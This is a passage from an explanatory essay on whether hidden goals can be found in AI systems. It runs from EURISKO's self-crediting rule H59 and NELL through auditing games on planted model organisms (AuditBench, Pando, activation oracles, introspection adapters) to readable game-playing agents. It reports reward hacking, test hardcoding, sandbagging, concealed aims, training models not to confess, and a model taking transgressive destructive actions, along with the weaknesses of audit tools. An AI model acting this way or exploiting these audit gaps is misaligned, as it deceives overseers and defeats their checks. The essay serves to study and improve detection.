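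One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat recalls that he and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but could not at first understand what it was doing so well. When they monitored it closely as it ran, they found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and, according to Johnson, did nothing useful.

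Explicit representation helped Lenat's team diagnose the problem. H59 had its own name, score and text, and every concept had a slot for its creator. Once the team saw what the rule was writing and where, they knew what was wrong and which rule was responsible.

But they had the rule's full text in front of them before that and didn't notice the problem. Adding a name to a list of discoverers looks harmless, and a rule should do it after making a real discovery. They also examined H59 only because its score was so high. A rule that falsely added its name to one conjecture in ten might have ended up with an ordinary score, and nobody would have had a reason to watch it.

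Other things being equal, EURISKO gave priority to rules with a higher Worth, so a rule that inflated its own Worth got more chances to run. H59 did not need to contain a goal of raising its own score for this to happen. As with the delivery robot's charging loop, the behaviour came from a rule together with the machinery around it, in this case the scoring system.

Lenat's team found this kind of cheating hard to prevent in general, because EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard. The team eventually set aside a small body of code that the rules could not modify. Under another heuristic, all heuristics written by the machine were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic happened to be one of the first EURISKO picked to delete.

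### Learning by the hundred thousand

*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) describes how Soar, a general problem-solving program from the 1980s, learns rules in a more disciplined way. When its rules do not settle what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal and works out an answer. It then traces which of the original facts the answer depended on and writes a new rule that goes straight from those facts to the answer.

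Suppose the delivery robot worked this way and had no rule for choosing between two waiting parcels. It might compare the two routes, find that taking the nearer parcel first used less power, and write a rule to do that in future. An inspector could trace the new rule back to that comparison, which was impossible with many of MYCIN's rules. The rule can still be too general. If the comparison relied on the lift working but the trace did not record this, the rule will not include that condition.

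In *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, Robert Doorenbos (1995) ran seven Soar programs until each had learned at least 100,000 rules, about ten times as many as XCON had in 1988. His work let a computer find the matching rules quickly, but that would not help people who already struggled to maintain XCON's rules by hand.

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, collected facts instead. It started reading web pages at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010, using the facts it already had to find more. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that after 67 days it had added 242,453 facts, about 74 percent of them correct. Estimated accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first third of the run to 71 percent in the second and 57 percent in the last.

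The October 2010 New York Times article *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* shows how one mistake could lead to others. NELL classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. It had already processed the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it processed "I deleted my files", it inferred that files were probably a baked good too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, looked through the category, noticed the pattern and corrected the original error.

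Nobody needs training to see that a file is not a baked good, and Mitchell could fix the error by changing one entry, which is a real advantage of readable facts. But a person who spent ten seconds on each fact, eight hours a day, would need 84 days to read everything NELL had recorded in 67 days.

### Where would "tires are usually black" go?

These programs suggest that a system may be hard to inspect because of how much it has to know, whatever form it stores that knowledge in. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) argues for this view against people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who had blamed the huge grids of numbers inside neural networks. 1a3orn suspects that any generally intelligent system must consist of many simple connected units, since nobody has built one any other way and brains work like that too. Among such systems, neural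 networks are relatively easy to study because a researcher can copy their grids and read every value, which is much harder with living neurons.

The essay's main claim doesn't depend on that suspicion. A language model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent everything people write about. 1a3orn therefore expects that any system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its format.

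No readable system has come close to predicting text that well, so the prediction can't be tested directly, but Cyc and NELL partly support it. Both stored their knowledge in a format designed for reading, and both grew too large for anyone to foresee what they would conclude. The format still let a reader see that one of NELL's facts was wrong and change it. The size of the world seems to explain most of the difficulty in predicting a system, but much less of the difficulty in reading a single item.

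Steven Byrnes, who had called the largest symbolic systems "giant inscrutable messes", framed a similar point as a dilemma in a comment on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). He asked whether the source code of a hypothetical readable AI would contain facts like "tires are usually black".

If an AI's code contained facts about things like tires, people would have to write down an enormous number of them, which Byrnes considers unrealistic, and the code would still be horribly complicated because the world is complicated. If the code didn't contain these facts, it would have to define an algorithm that learned them itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the algorithm that produced GPT-3 was too, and Yudkowsky considers GPT-3 inscrutable.

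NELL is a middle way between the two. Its programmers did not write the belief about files and baked goods, but they chose its format. Byrnes allows that learning might work in some more legible way. If it did, an inspector could look up what the system believed about tires, even if it had a billion other beliefs. The inspector would have to know what to look up, because reading all billion at NELL's ten seconds each would take about 950 years.

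### Legg's theorem

Wyeth calls his essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". The most exact piece of that justification is a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next one. A predictor *p* learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, however late. The complexity of a sequence, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

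The theorem says that if *p* can learn every sequence with complexity up to *n*, then

*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

For any predictor, the proof builds a sequence that defeats it by making each digit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, the predictor might guess 0 at first and then repeat the most recent digit of the sequence.

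| Digits so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong every time, although the sequence just alternates. A program can generate a sequence that defeats the predictor using only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor could learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence that defeats it would have to be more complex than *n*, so the predictor would have to be nearly that complex too.

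The theorem applies only to predictors that must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. A predictor can be simpler than a particular sequence it learns. For example, if a sequence begins with a million random digits and then continues with 0s forever, its complexity is about a million, but a program that always guesses 0 will learn it.

Legg also proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once *n* is large enough. For the hundredth digit, that allows more than 10³⁰ steps. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and the theorem does not imply that tires, parcels or traffic produce such sequences.

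The short predictor is impractical because it tries every program up to a certain length, which could take around 10⁶⁰ steps after a hundred digits. A predictor that has to answer quickly probably needs a lot of stored knowledge, which is close to what Wyeth wants to say, but this is a plausible guess about efficiency that the theorem does not establish. Legg notes that the result also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, though "complex" may then mean slow instead of long.

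Length also doesn't determine whether people can understand something. A telephone directory is long but readable. But a one-line program can take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Mathematicians have spent decades trying to prove that this always reaches 1, a claim known as the Collatz conjecture.

Wyeth applies the theorem to language models by pointing out that their training algorithm is fairly simple but the trained model is not. People compare the trained model with a universal predictor because it can pick up new patterns from the text it is given. The comparison is reasonable as an illustration, but no language model learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity, so the theorem does not establish how complex a model must be to do what current ones do.

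### Limits on how a program is built

The Collatz program suggests one reply to all this. Engineers who want to prove something about a program usually restrict how they write it from the start, so that it never contains a puzzle like that one.

Some of the rules Soar learned took so long to match that learning made the program slower. To fix this, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, restricted each attribute of an object to one value at a time. The work of matching a rule then grew in proportion to its number of conditions, where before it could grow exponentially. PROSE's designers had made a similar trade-off when they accepted a language without "not". EURISKO was also restricted, since no learned rule could alter its protected code.

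Legg's second theorem seems to count against this approach. In any consistent formal system, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find one, and print the predictor it was about. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which the first theorem rules out. Legg estimates that the limit is a complexity of roughly 1,000.

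He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But his theorem rules out proofs of one extremely strong claim, that a predictor will learn everything up to a certain level. It does not rule out proofs that a predictor never sends an email, or that a satellite reports being in position only if it believes it is.

A more serious limit is that restricting the form of what a system learns does little to restrict its content. Engineers could prove that every fact NELL adds has the right format and that NELL never edits its own code, but it could still learn false facts, such as that files are a baked good.

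### A readable goal beside an unreadable model

Another reply is to keep only the system's goal readable, and not its model of the world. People would have to accept something like this from any system that knew much more than they did. Wyeth doubts that a short, elegant algorithm is safe in itself, but he expects a deeper understanding of intelligence would let designers choose wisely what the algorithm optimises.

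Suppose the delivery robot has a learned model of its building, made of a billion unnamed numbers, and one written goal, "parcel delivered". Something has to determine when the goal is met. If a barcode scanner does this, the goal does not depend on the model, but the robot can meet it without delivering anything, like the courier program that left its parcels in the van.

If the model determines what counts as a parcel and as delivery, the goal has to point to the parts of the model that represent them. Someone must find and check those parts, which raises the problem of labels again. The check may also go out of date. After another year of learning, the model might represent boxes and padded envelopes separately, with the goal still connected only to boxes. The system would then leave the envelopes undelivered, even though the written goal had not changed.

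EURISKO's Worth score was readable and had a clear purpose, but the program calculated it partly from a record of what each rule had discovered, and a learned rule, H59, could write to that record. Protecting the code that calculates a score does not help if a learned rule can feed it false data.

The separation works best when the system's success can be checked independently of its model. A Traveller battle has a winner regardless of how EURISKO represents energy guns, and a mathematical proof can also be checked without relying on the model of the system that produced it.

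### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Suppose an AI wrote a proof of the Collatz conjecture that was too long for anyone to follow, and Lean accepted it.

Whether Lean accepted the proof would not depend on how the AI found it or whether anyone understood it. To rely on the result, a mathematician would need to trust Lean and read the statement it checked, including the rule for getting from each number to the next. If someone had entered that rule wrongly, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a different statement. But the statement is only a few lines long, and mathematicians could check it without following the proof.

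A machine-checked proof that an AI has no hidden goals would be convenient, because an inspector could likewise leave the system unread. But the inspector would first have to state formally what "no hidden goals" means, just as mathematicians have to write down the Collatz conjecture before Lean can check a proof of it.

An inspector can prove that a system lacks each goal on a list of suspected goals, but cannot prove that the list includes every goal worth suspecting, so a goal that nobody has written down can stay hidden. After Lenat's team caught H59 adding its name to discoveries it had not made, they could have written a precise condition forbidding any rule from doing this, and a program could have checked for violations. Before that, they had no particular reason to think of the condition.

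The inspector could instead state what the system should do and prove that the system always does it, ruling out any goal that would make it do anything else. For the six-rule delivery robot, one statement about parcels would expose the charging loop. For a system that deals with the whole world, the statement would have to define acceptable behaviour in every situation the system might meet. Somebody would also have to connect the words in it, such as "parcel" and "harm", to a model that nobody can read.

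## How well can hidden goals be found in neural networks now?

Nobody has a formal statement of "no hidden goals" to check a neural network against, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have planted hidden goals. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and investigators who don't know the goal try to find it. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw like this a model organism.

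In the best-known game, a chatbot has a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It has learned that reward models favor dozens of odd features in answers, so it adds those features to its own. For example, it puts chocolate in every recipe. The investigators win if they find the single goal behind these habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the game with four teams of human investigators in 2025, and that three teams found the goal.

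That result is encouraging, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with this game, tools for looking inside the model had helped by leading investigators to the training data that planted the aim. In an ordinary model, such data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

Another game used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, write that none of ten detection methods reliably identified them.

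### Looking inside a network

A black-box tool shows an investigator only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box tool also lets the investigator read or change the numbers inside the model. Most white-box tools work on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text.

A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the usual hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features overlap and each number helps represent many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these features. It learns a large set of directions and is trained to rebuild every activation by adding up only a few of them.

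Suppose an activation had just two numbers, and the autoencoder had learned the directions (1, 0) for recipes, (0, 1) for chocolate and (0.6, 0.8) for birthdays. It could rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) from 1.2 of "recipes" and 1.6 of "chocolate", or from 2 of "birthdays". The penalty for using many directions favours the second answer, so the tool would report birthdays. A person or a language model names each direction afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The name can be wrong, just as the driving network's "pedestrian" symbol could be.

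Researchers can use a steering vector to change a model's activations as well as read them. To make one for honesty, they record the activations on pairs of honest and dishonest examples and take the difference. They add this difference to the model's activations as it writes an answer, and compare that answer with the one it gives without the vector.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. Each required the oracle to answer a question about the instructions a chatbot had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or guess the words just before or after a passage.

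They then tried the oracle on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. On two of three tests with secret-keeping models, it matched or beat the best black-box method, which had the model continue a user's message beginning "The secret is". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such tools are hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. The secret-word test mostly avoids this, because the word is not in the text.

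### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench compares these tools on the same 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, so each behaviour appears in four models.

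The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

| Extra tool | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The target continues many plain texts | Black-box | 58.0% |
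| The target writes many user messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The target answers many prompts with the first words of its reply already chosen | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. The investigator never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

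White-box tools helped most with the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The five white-box tools averaged 46.9 percent success on these models, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, so the other four tools averaged about 51 percent. On models trained on conversations with the milder method, white-box tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by three or four points.

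In one case, a white-box tool worked as its designers hoped. A model expressed scepticism whenever a user discussed specific laws on AI. The investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's output included features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias showed. However, the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

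In other cases the investigator had useful evidence but missed what it meant, much as Lenat's team read the text of H59 without seeing what was wrong. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. False clues could be worse than none, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

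The success rates overstate how well every tool works, because an investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and knew there was a behaviour to find. The best score is also partly due to how the researchers planted the behaviours. Plain text continuation succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents, which had learned about their behaviour from plain text, but it had a modest advantage or none on the other models.

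Even an audit that catches 58 percent of hidden behaviours gives limited reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has one from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. On the hardest kind of AuditBench model, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, and at that rate the chance falls only to about 8 percent. Repeating the audit may not help much, because a tool that misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again.

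### Recovering a rule that somebody wrote

Many of AuditBench's behaviours are loosely defined, so a language model had to judge whether a guess was right. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Pando* by planting exact rules. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no after reading ten facts about a case. Each model followed a decision tree that used one to four of those facts. For instance, a model deciding whether to break a safety policy might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Such a rule is as readable, when written down, as any of the delivery robot's rules.

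An investigator saw ten of a target model's decisions, along with one tool's output for those ten cases. It wrote down its guess at the rule behind the decisions, and a second language model used that guess to predict the target's other decisions. Some targets had learned to give their true reasons when asked, some had learned to give none, and some gave false reasons, naming only facts that played no part in the decision.

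When the models' explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the models gave no reasons or false ones, the best white-box tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how much a small change to each fact would shift the answer. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words the network would produce if it stopped there.

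Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the investigator has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision about it. The best possible accuracy with *W* exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* beyond what the investigator could already work out. If the model's explanation already settles the answer, *I* is zero and even a perfect white-box tool adds nothing. A tool can therefore look impressive in a game where a well-chosen question would have done the same job.

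The failed tools' output mostly reflected the facts in the prompt and their values, and only weakly reflected which facts had determined the answer. A report that the network has represented "oversight: low" is correct, but an investigator can't tell from it whether the model would behave differently if oversight were high.

### Training models to report on themselves

Another approach is to make the model's own answers more trustworthy. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

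The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret second aim, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address while planning a day trip, and told it to keep the aim confidential. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret aim. The retrained model reliably admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, and confessed falsely at most 1 percent of the time. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

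Surprisingly, training a model to admit mistakes about school facts also makes it more likely to admit a secret plan. But the secret aims were in the model's written instructions, which whoever runs the model could read. The experiment is good evidence that training can make a model more honest about what someone has told it to do, but much weaker evidence that it could report an aim it acquired in training.

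Shenoy and colleagues gave hundreds of models known behaviours and trained one small add-on, an introspection adapter, that made each model describe its own planted behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for theirs, so the adapter's lead may be one point rather than six.

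The adapter also gave a weak signal for the models that deliberately did badly on tests. 33.0 percent of its answers about them described this kind of behaviour, compared with 15.8 percent of its answers about similar models that were not doing it.

Its most instructive result comes from a copy of the chatbot that tries to get high scores from reward models. With the adapter, the chatbot's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 odd habits, compared with only 2 without the adapter. But none of the answers mentioned this goal, so an inspector would still have had to work out the intention that connected the habits.

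### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic has had some success in finding a model's central aim with natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short text and another copy to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, on the theory that this can happen only if the text contains what the activation represented.

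An automated investigator using this tool identified the chatbot's underlying aim in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, without access to the training data that had planted it. With other white-box tools, it succeeded in less than 3 percent. The tool was a large improvement, but at least 85 percent of attempts still failed on a model known to have a hidden aim.

The texts are easy to read but not always true. The training does not check their accuracy, and some texts describe phrases that never appeared in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and try to confirm them by other means. In one check, a text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, turned the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model.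 The rhyme changed as they predicted about half the time.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since reduced the number of false claims. They also found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks, so a closer match between activations does not guarantee a more useful description.

### The same quirk, made differently

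The differences between AuditBench's four kinds of model suggest that these games may partly measure how researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often.

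An activation oracle identified the quirk in 41.1 percent of attempts on average, but the rate depended heavily on how the model had acquired the quirk. It was 10.8 percent for models that had acquired it during one stage of their normal training, which is closer to how an unintended flaw would arise. It averaged 16.3 percent for models that had learned the quirk only by imitating the answers of another model that had it. Chance doesn't seem to explain the variation, because shuffling the training data made little difference in the one family of models where this was tested.

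These models were very small, with about a billion weights each, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a dangerous aim. Still, two models that behave alike can differ greatly in how easily a tool reads them. A success rate from one kind of model organism is therefore weak evidence about another kind, and even weaker evidence about an ordinary model.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in October in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. When they asked one of the *Pando* models to explain a decision, it gave no explanation because it had learned to answer only yes or no. When they retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

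In medical models that Wang and colleagues had trained to be biased, more damage to a model's abilities did not always go with worse results from a white-box tool, so researchers can't correct for damage by assuming that it does. Among models biased by a patient's race, the tool revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models biased by gender, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage caused the differences.

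### Goals that nobody planted

A planted quirk is most useful for showing that a tool doesn't work. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that struggles to recover a short rule from a small model is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, which is harder. Their argument is reasonable, although results from the retrained *Pando* models suggest that some of the failures may have come from damage to the target models.

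Successes are harder to generalise, because planted quirks tend to stand out. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's outputs before and after someone plants the aim of pleasing reward models, and the top differences include words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Szablewski and colleagues likewise got their best results by comparing a model with its version from before the quirk was planted. If a goal developed gradually in ordinary training, there may be no earlier version clearly free of it to use for comparison.

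Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tried white-box tools on behaviours nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. For many such cases, they then asked a language model to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour.

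Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. Karvonen and colleagues think similar tools do better in auditing games because a planted secret stands out from the conversation, while the cause of an ordinary behaviour is already in the prompt. This evidence is indirect, since misreading a variable name is not a hidden goal, but it counts against assuming that success in the games will carry over.

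Developers already use white-box tools to examine models before release. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues later showed that a language model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so the tool may have been less necessary than it seemed.

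Other uses look for things that nobody planted in the model, so there is no known answer to check the results against. Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected a test in 16 percent of the transcripts from one coding evaluation, although Claude never said so, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. We would expect a higher rate in tests, which gives some reason to trust the tool. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report published with the model, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that white-box analysis indicates it is aware that they are transgressive.

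Introspection adapters also seem less sensitive to behaviours that were already in the model when the adapter was trained. In tests by Shenoy and colleagues, the adapter described two AuditBench behaviours in 22 and 26 percent of its answers when they were added after its training. The rates fell to 8 and 10 percent when the behaviours were already in the model used to train the adapter. Without the adapter, the rates were zero.

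*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most promising evidence on behaviours that researchers did not plant. The team trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and sees how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the hidden tendency needs less training to show it openly.

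Kane and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that occasionally claims to have run code it never ran. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered these false claims, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5 percent of the adjustable weights produced 64 percent of the level of false claims that training all of them did. For anger and drug recommendations, it produced zero percent. The researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. It also needs examples of the behaviour to train on, so an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it.

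## Would a neurosymbolic design make hidden goals easier to find?

An auditor looking for a hidden goal in a neural network has no obvious place to start, because the same weights may help to recognise a picture, recall a fact and choose an action. In a neurosymbolic system, separate parts do these jobs and pass named symbols to one another, so the auditor can check one part at a time. How much this helps depends on where the hidden goal is.

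### One aim, six hiding places

Suppose the office replaces its delivery robot with a neurosymbolic one. A network turns camera images into named concepts, such as "parcel waiting". A knowledge base holds the floor plan and the staff directory. A language model writes possible plans for the morning's requests, a search program works out what each plan would result in, and a second network scores those outcomes. The robot carries out the highest-scoring plan. Its one declared goal is still to deliver every parcel.

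During training, people could press a "thank you" button on the robot, and each press counted as a reward. Some staff always press it and others never do. The robot has learned to give priority to the people who press it, although nobody declared this as a goal. The aim behind this habit could be in any of six parts of the system.

| Part | What an inspector can see | Where the aim could sit |
|---|---|---|
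| Camera network | Which concepts it reports for scenes whose contents are known | It notices a parcel sooner if the sender presses the button |
| Named concepts | Each name and its current score | "Parcel waiting" scores 0.97 for people who press the button and 0.93 for others |
| Knowledge base | Every statement and who added it | A true statement, such as "the third floor gets busy after 11", puts those people first |
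| Language model | Every plan it writes | It rarely writes a plan that starts with anyone else |
| Search program | Which plans it examined, and in what order | It runs out of time before it reaches the other plans |
| Scoring network | The score of each plan | It adds a few points for plans that lead to a press |

The scoring network is probably the most likely place for a hidden goal, because it learns to favour whatever earned rewards in training. Its output is easy to read, but nobody can tell from a score of 84 what the network gave points for.

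Named inputs make a hidden aim easier to detect. Suppose going to Dana first takes eight minutes and going to Lee first takes nine, but the scores are 81 and 84, respectively. The auditor can swap Dana's and Lee's records of pressing the button without changing anything else. If the scores also swap, the auditor has good evidence of the aim. With a purely neural robot, the auditor might have to stage two mornings that differed only in this respect.

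The swap works only if the record of button presses is a named input. If the scoring network instead relies on the difference between concept scores of 0.97 and 0.93, editing the record will change nothing. Rounding the scores to yes or no would close that route, but not the others in the table.

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) divides an audit of such a system into three questions. The log of the symbolic process shows why the system took a step when it did. A record of checks shows whether the step satisfied the formal rules. The only evidence of what the language model weighed is its own account, which may not match what it computed. The paper recommends marking which parts of an explanation the design guarantees and which are only a best effort. For the thank-you robot, neither of the two reliable records would show a problem. The log would show that the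 robot went to Lee because that plan had the highest score, and the record of checks would show that no rule forbade it.

In a November 2026 paper from a workshop on neurosymbolic methods, Marra and colleagues set two conditions for considering a hybrid interpretable by design. The symbolic reasoning must have bounded complexity, and the neural and symbolic parts must attach the same meanings to the symbols. Cyc would have trouble meeting the first condition, and a network that has learned a reasoning shortcut fails the second. The conditions suit designs in which networks only supply the symbols and written rules do the rest. A robot with a learned scoring network could meet both conditions in its symbolic part and still have an aim that nobody declared.

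### The Pong player that watched its opponent

The best practical evidence comes from a very simple video game. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents that work in stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position. The next calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed, using formulas that people chose. A small network with two layers of 64 units learns to pick moves from these relations, and the team then converts it into a decision tree. The tree itself plays the game, so anyone who reads it can see the rules the agent uses to choose its moves.

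In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. The team examined how the tree chose a move and found that it used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This had worked because the computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

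To check, the team made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The tree's score fell to about the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary neural agents, which had evidently learned the same trick. The team had also made importance maps showing which parts of an image affected the neural agents' decisions. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly.

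The team fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use, and the resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

This is close to a direct comparison, because both kinds of agent had the same fault and it was visible only in the readable one. Nobody had planted the fault, and Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. But they had designed the agents they inspected to be inspectable, and importance maps are only one tool for studying a network. Anyone who thought of hiding the opponent could have found the fault without a tree, but reading the tree suggested what to hide.

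The Pong player also had its intended goal, which was to win points. Its bad way of tracking the ball was more like a mistaken belief than a hidden goal.

Another of the team's games, Kangaroo, comes closer. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Both the ordinary and the readable agents tended to stay and punch monkeys. An auditor could learn this by watching a single game, and the cause was the game's scoring. When the team added a reward for moving towards the joey, the readable agents completed the level.

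Rewards written in readable terms can go wrong too. In a skiing game, the team rewarded an agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags, so that it would learn to pass between them. The agent learned to stop between them instead, and the team had to add a reward for speed. Like the designers of EURISKO's war game, the team understood every term in its rule but did not foresee the best way to satisfy it.

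Delfosse and colleagues report that these readable agents did at least as well as ordinary neural agents in all nine games tested, though in Boxing the version with human guidance scored 69 to the neural agents' 90. The comparison favoured the readable agents, because they got a nearly perfect list of objects from the game's memory, while the neural agents had to work from images. The method does not yet cover games like Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent needs to understand a maze as well as a list of objects.

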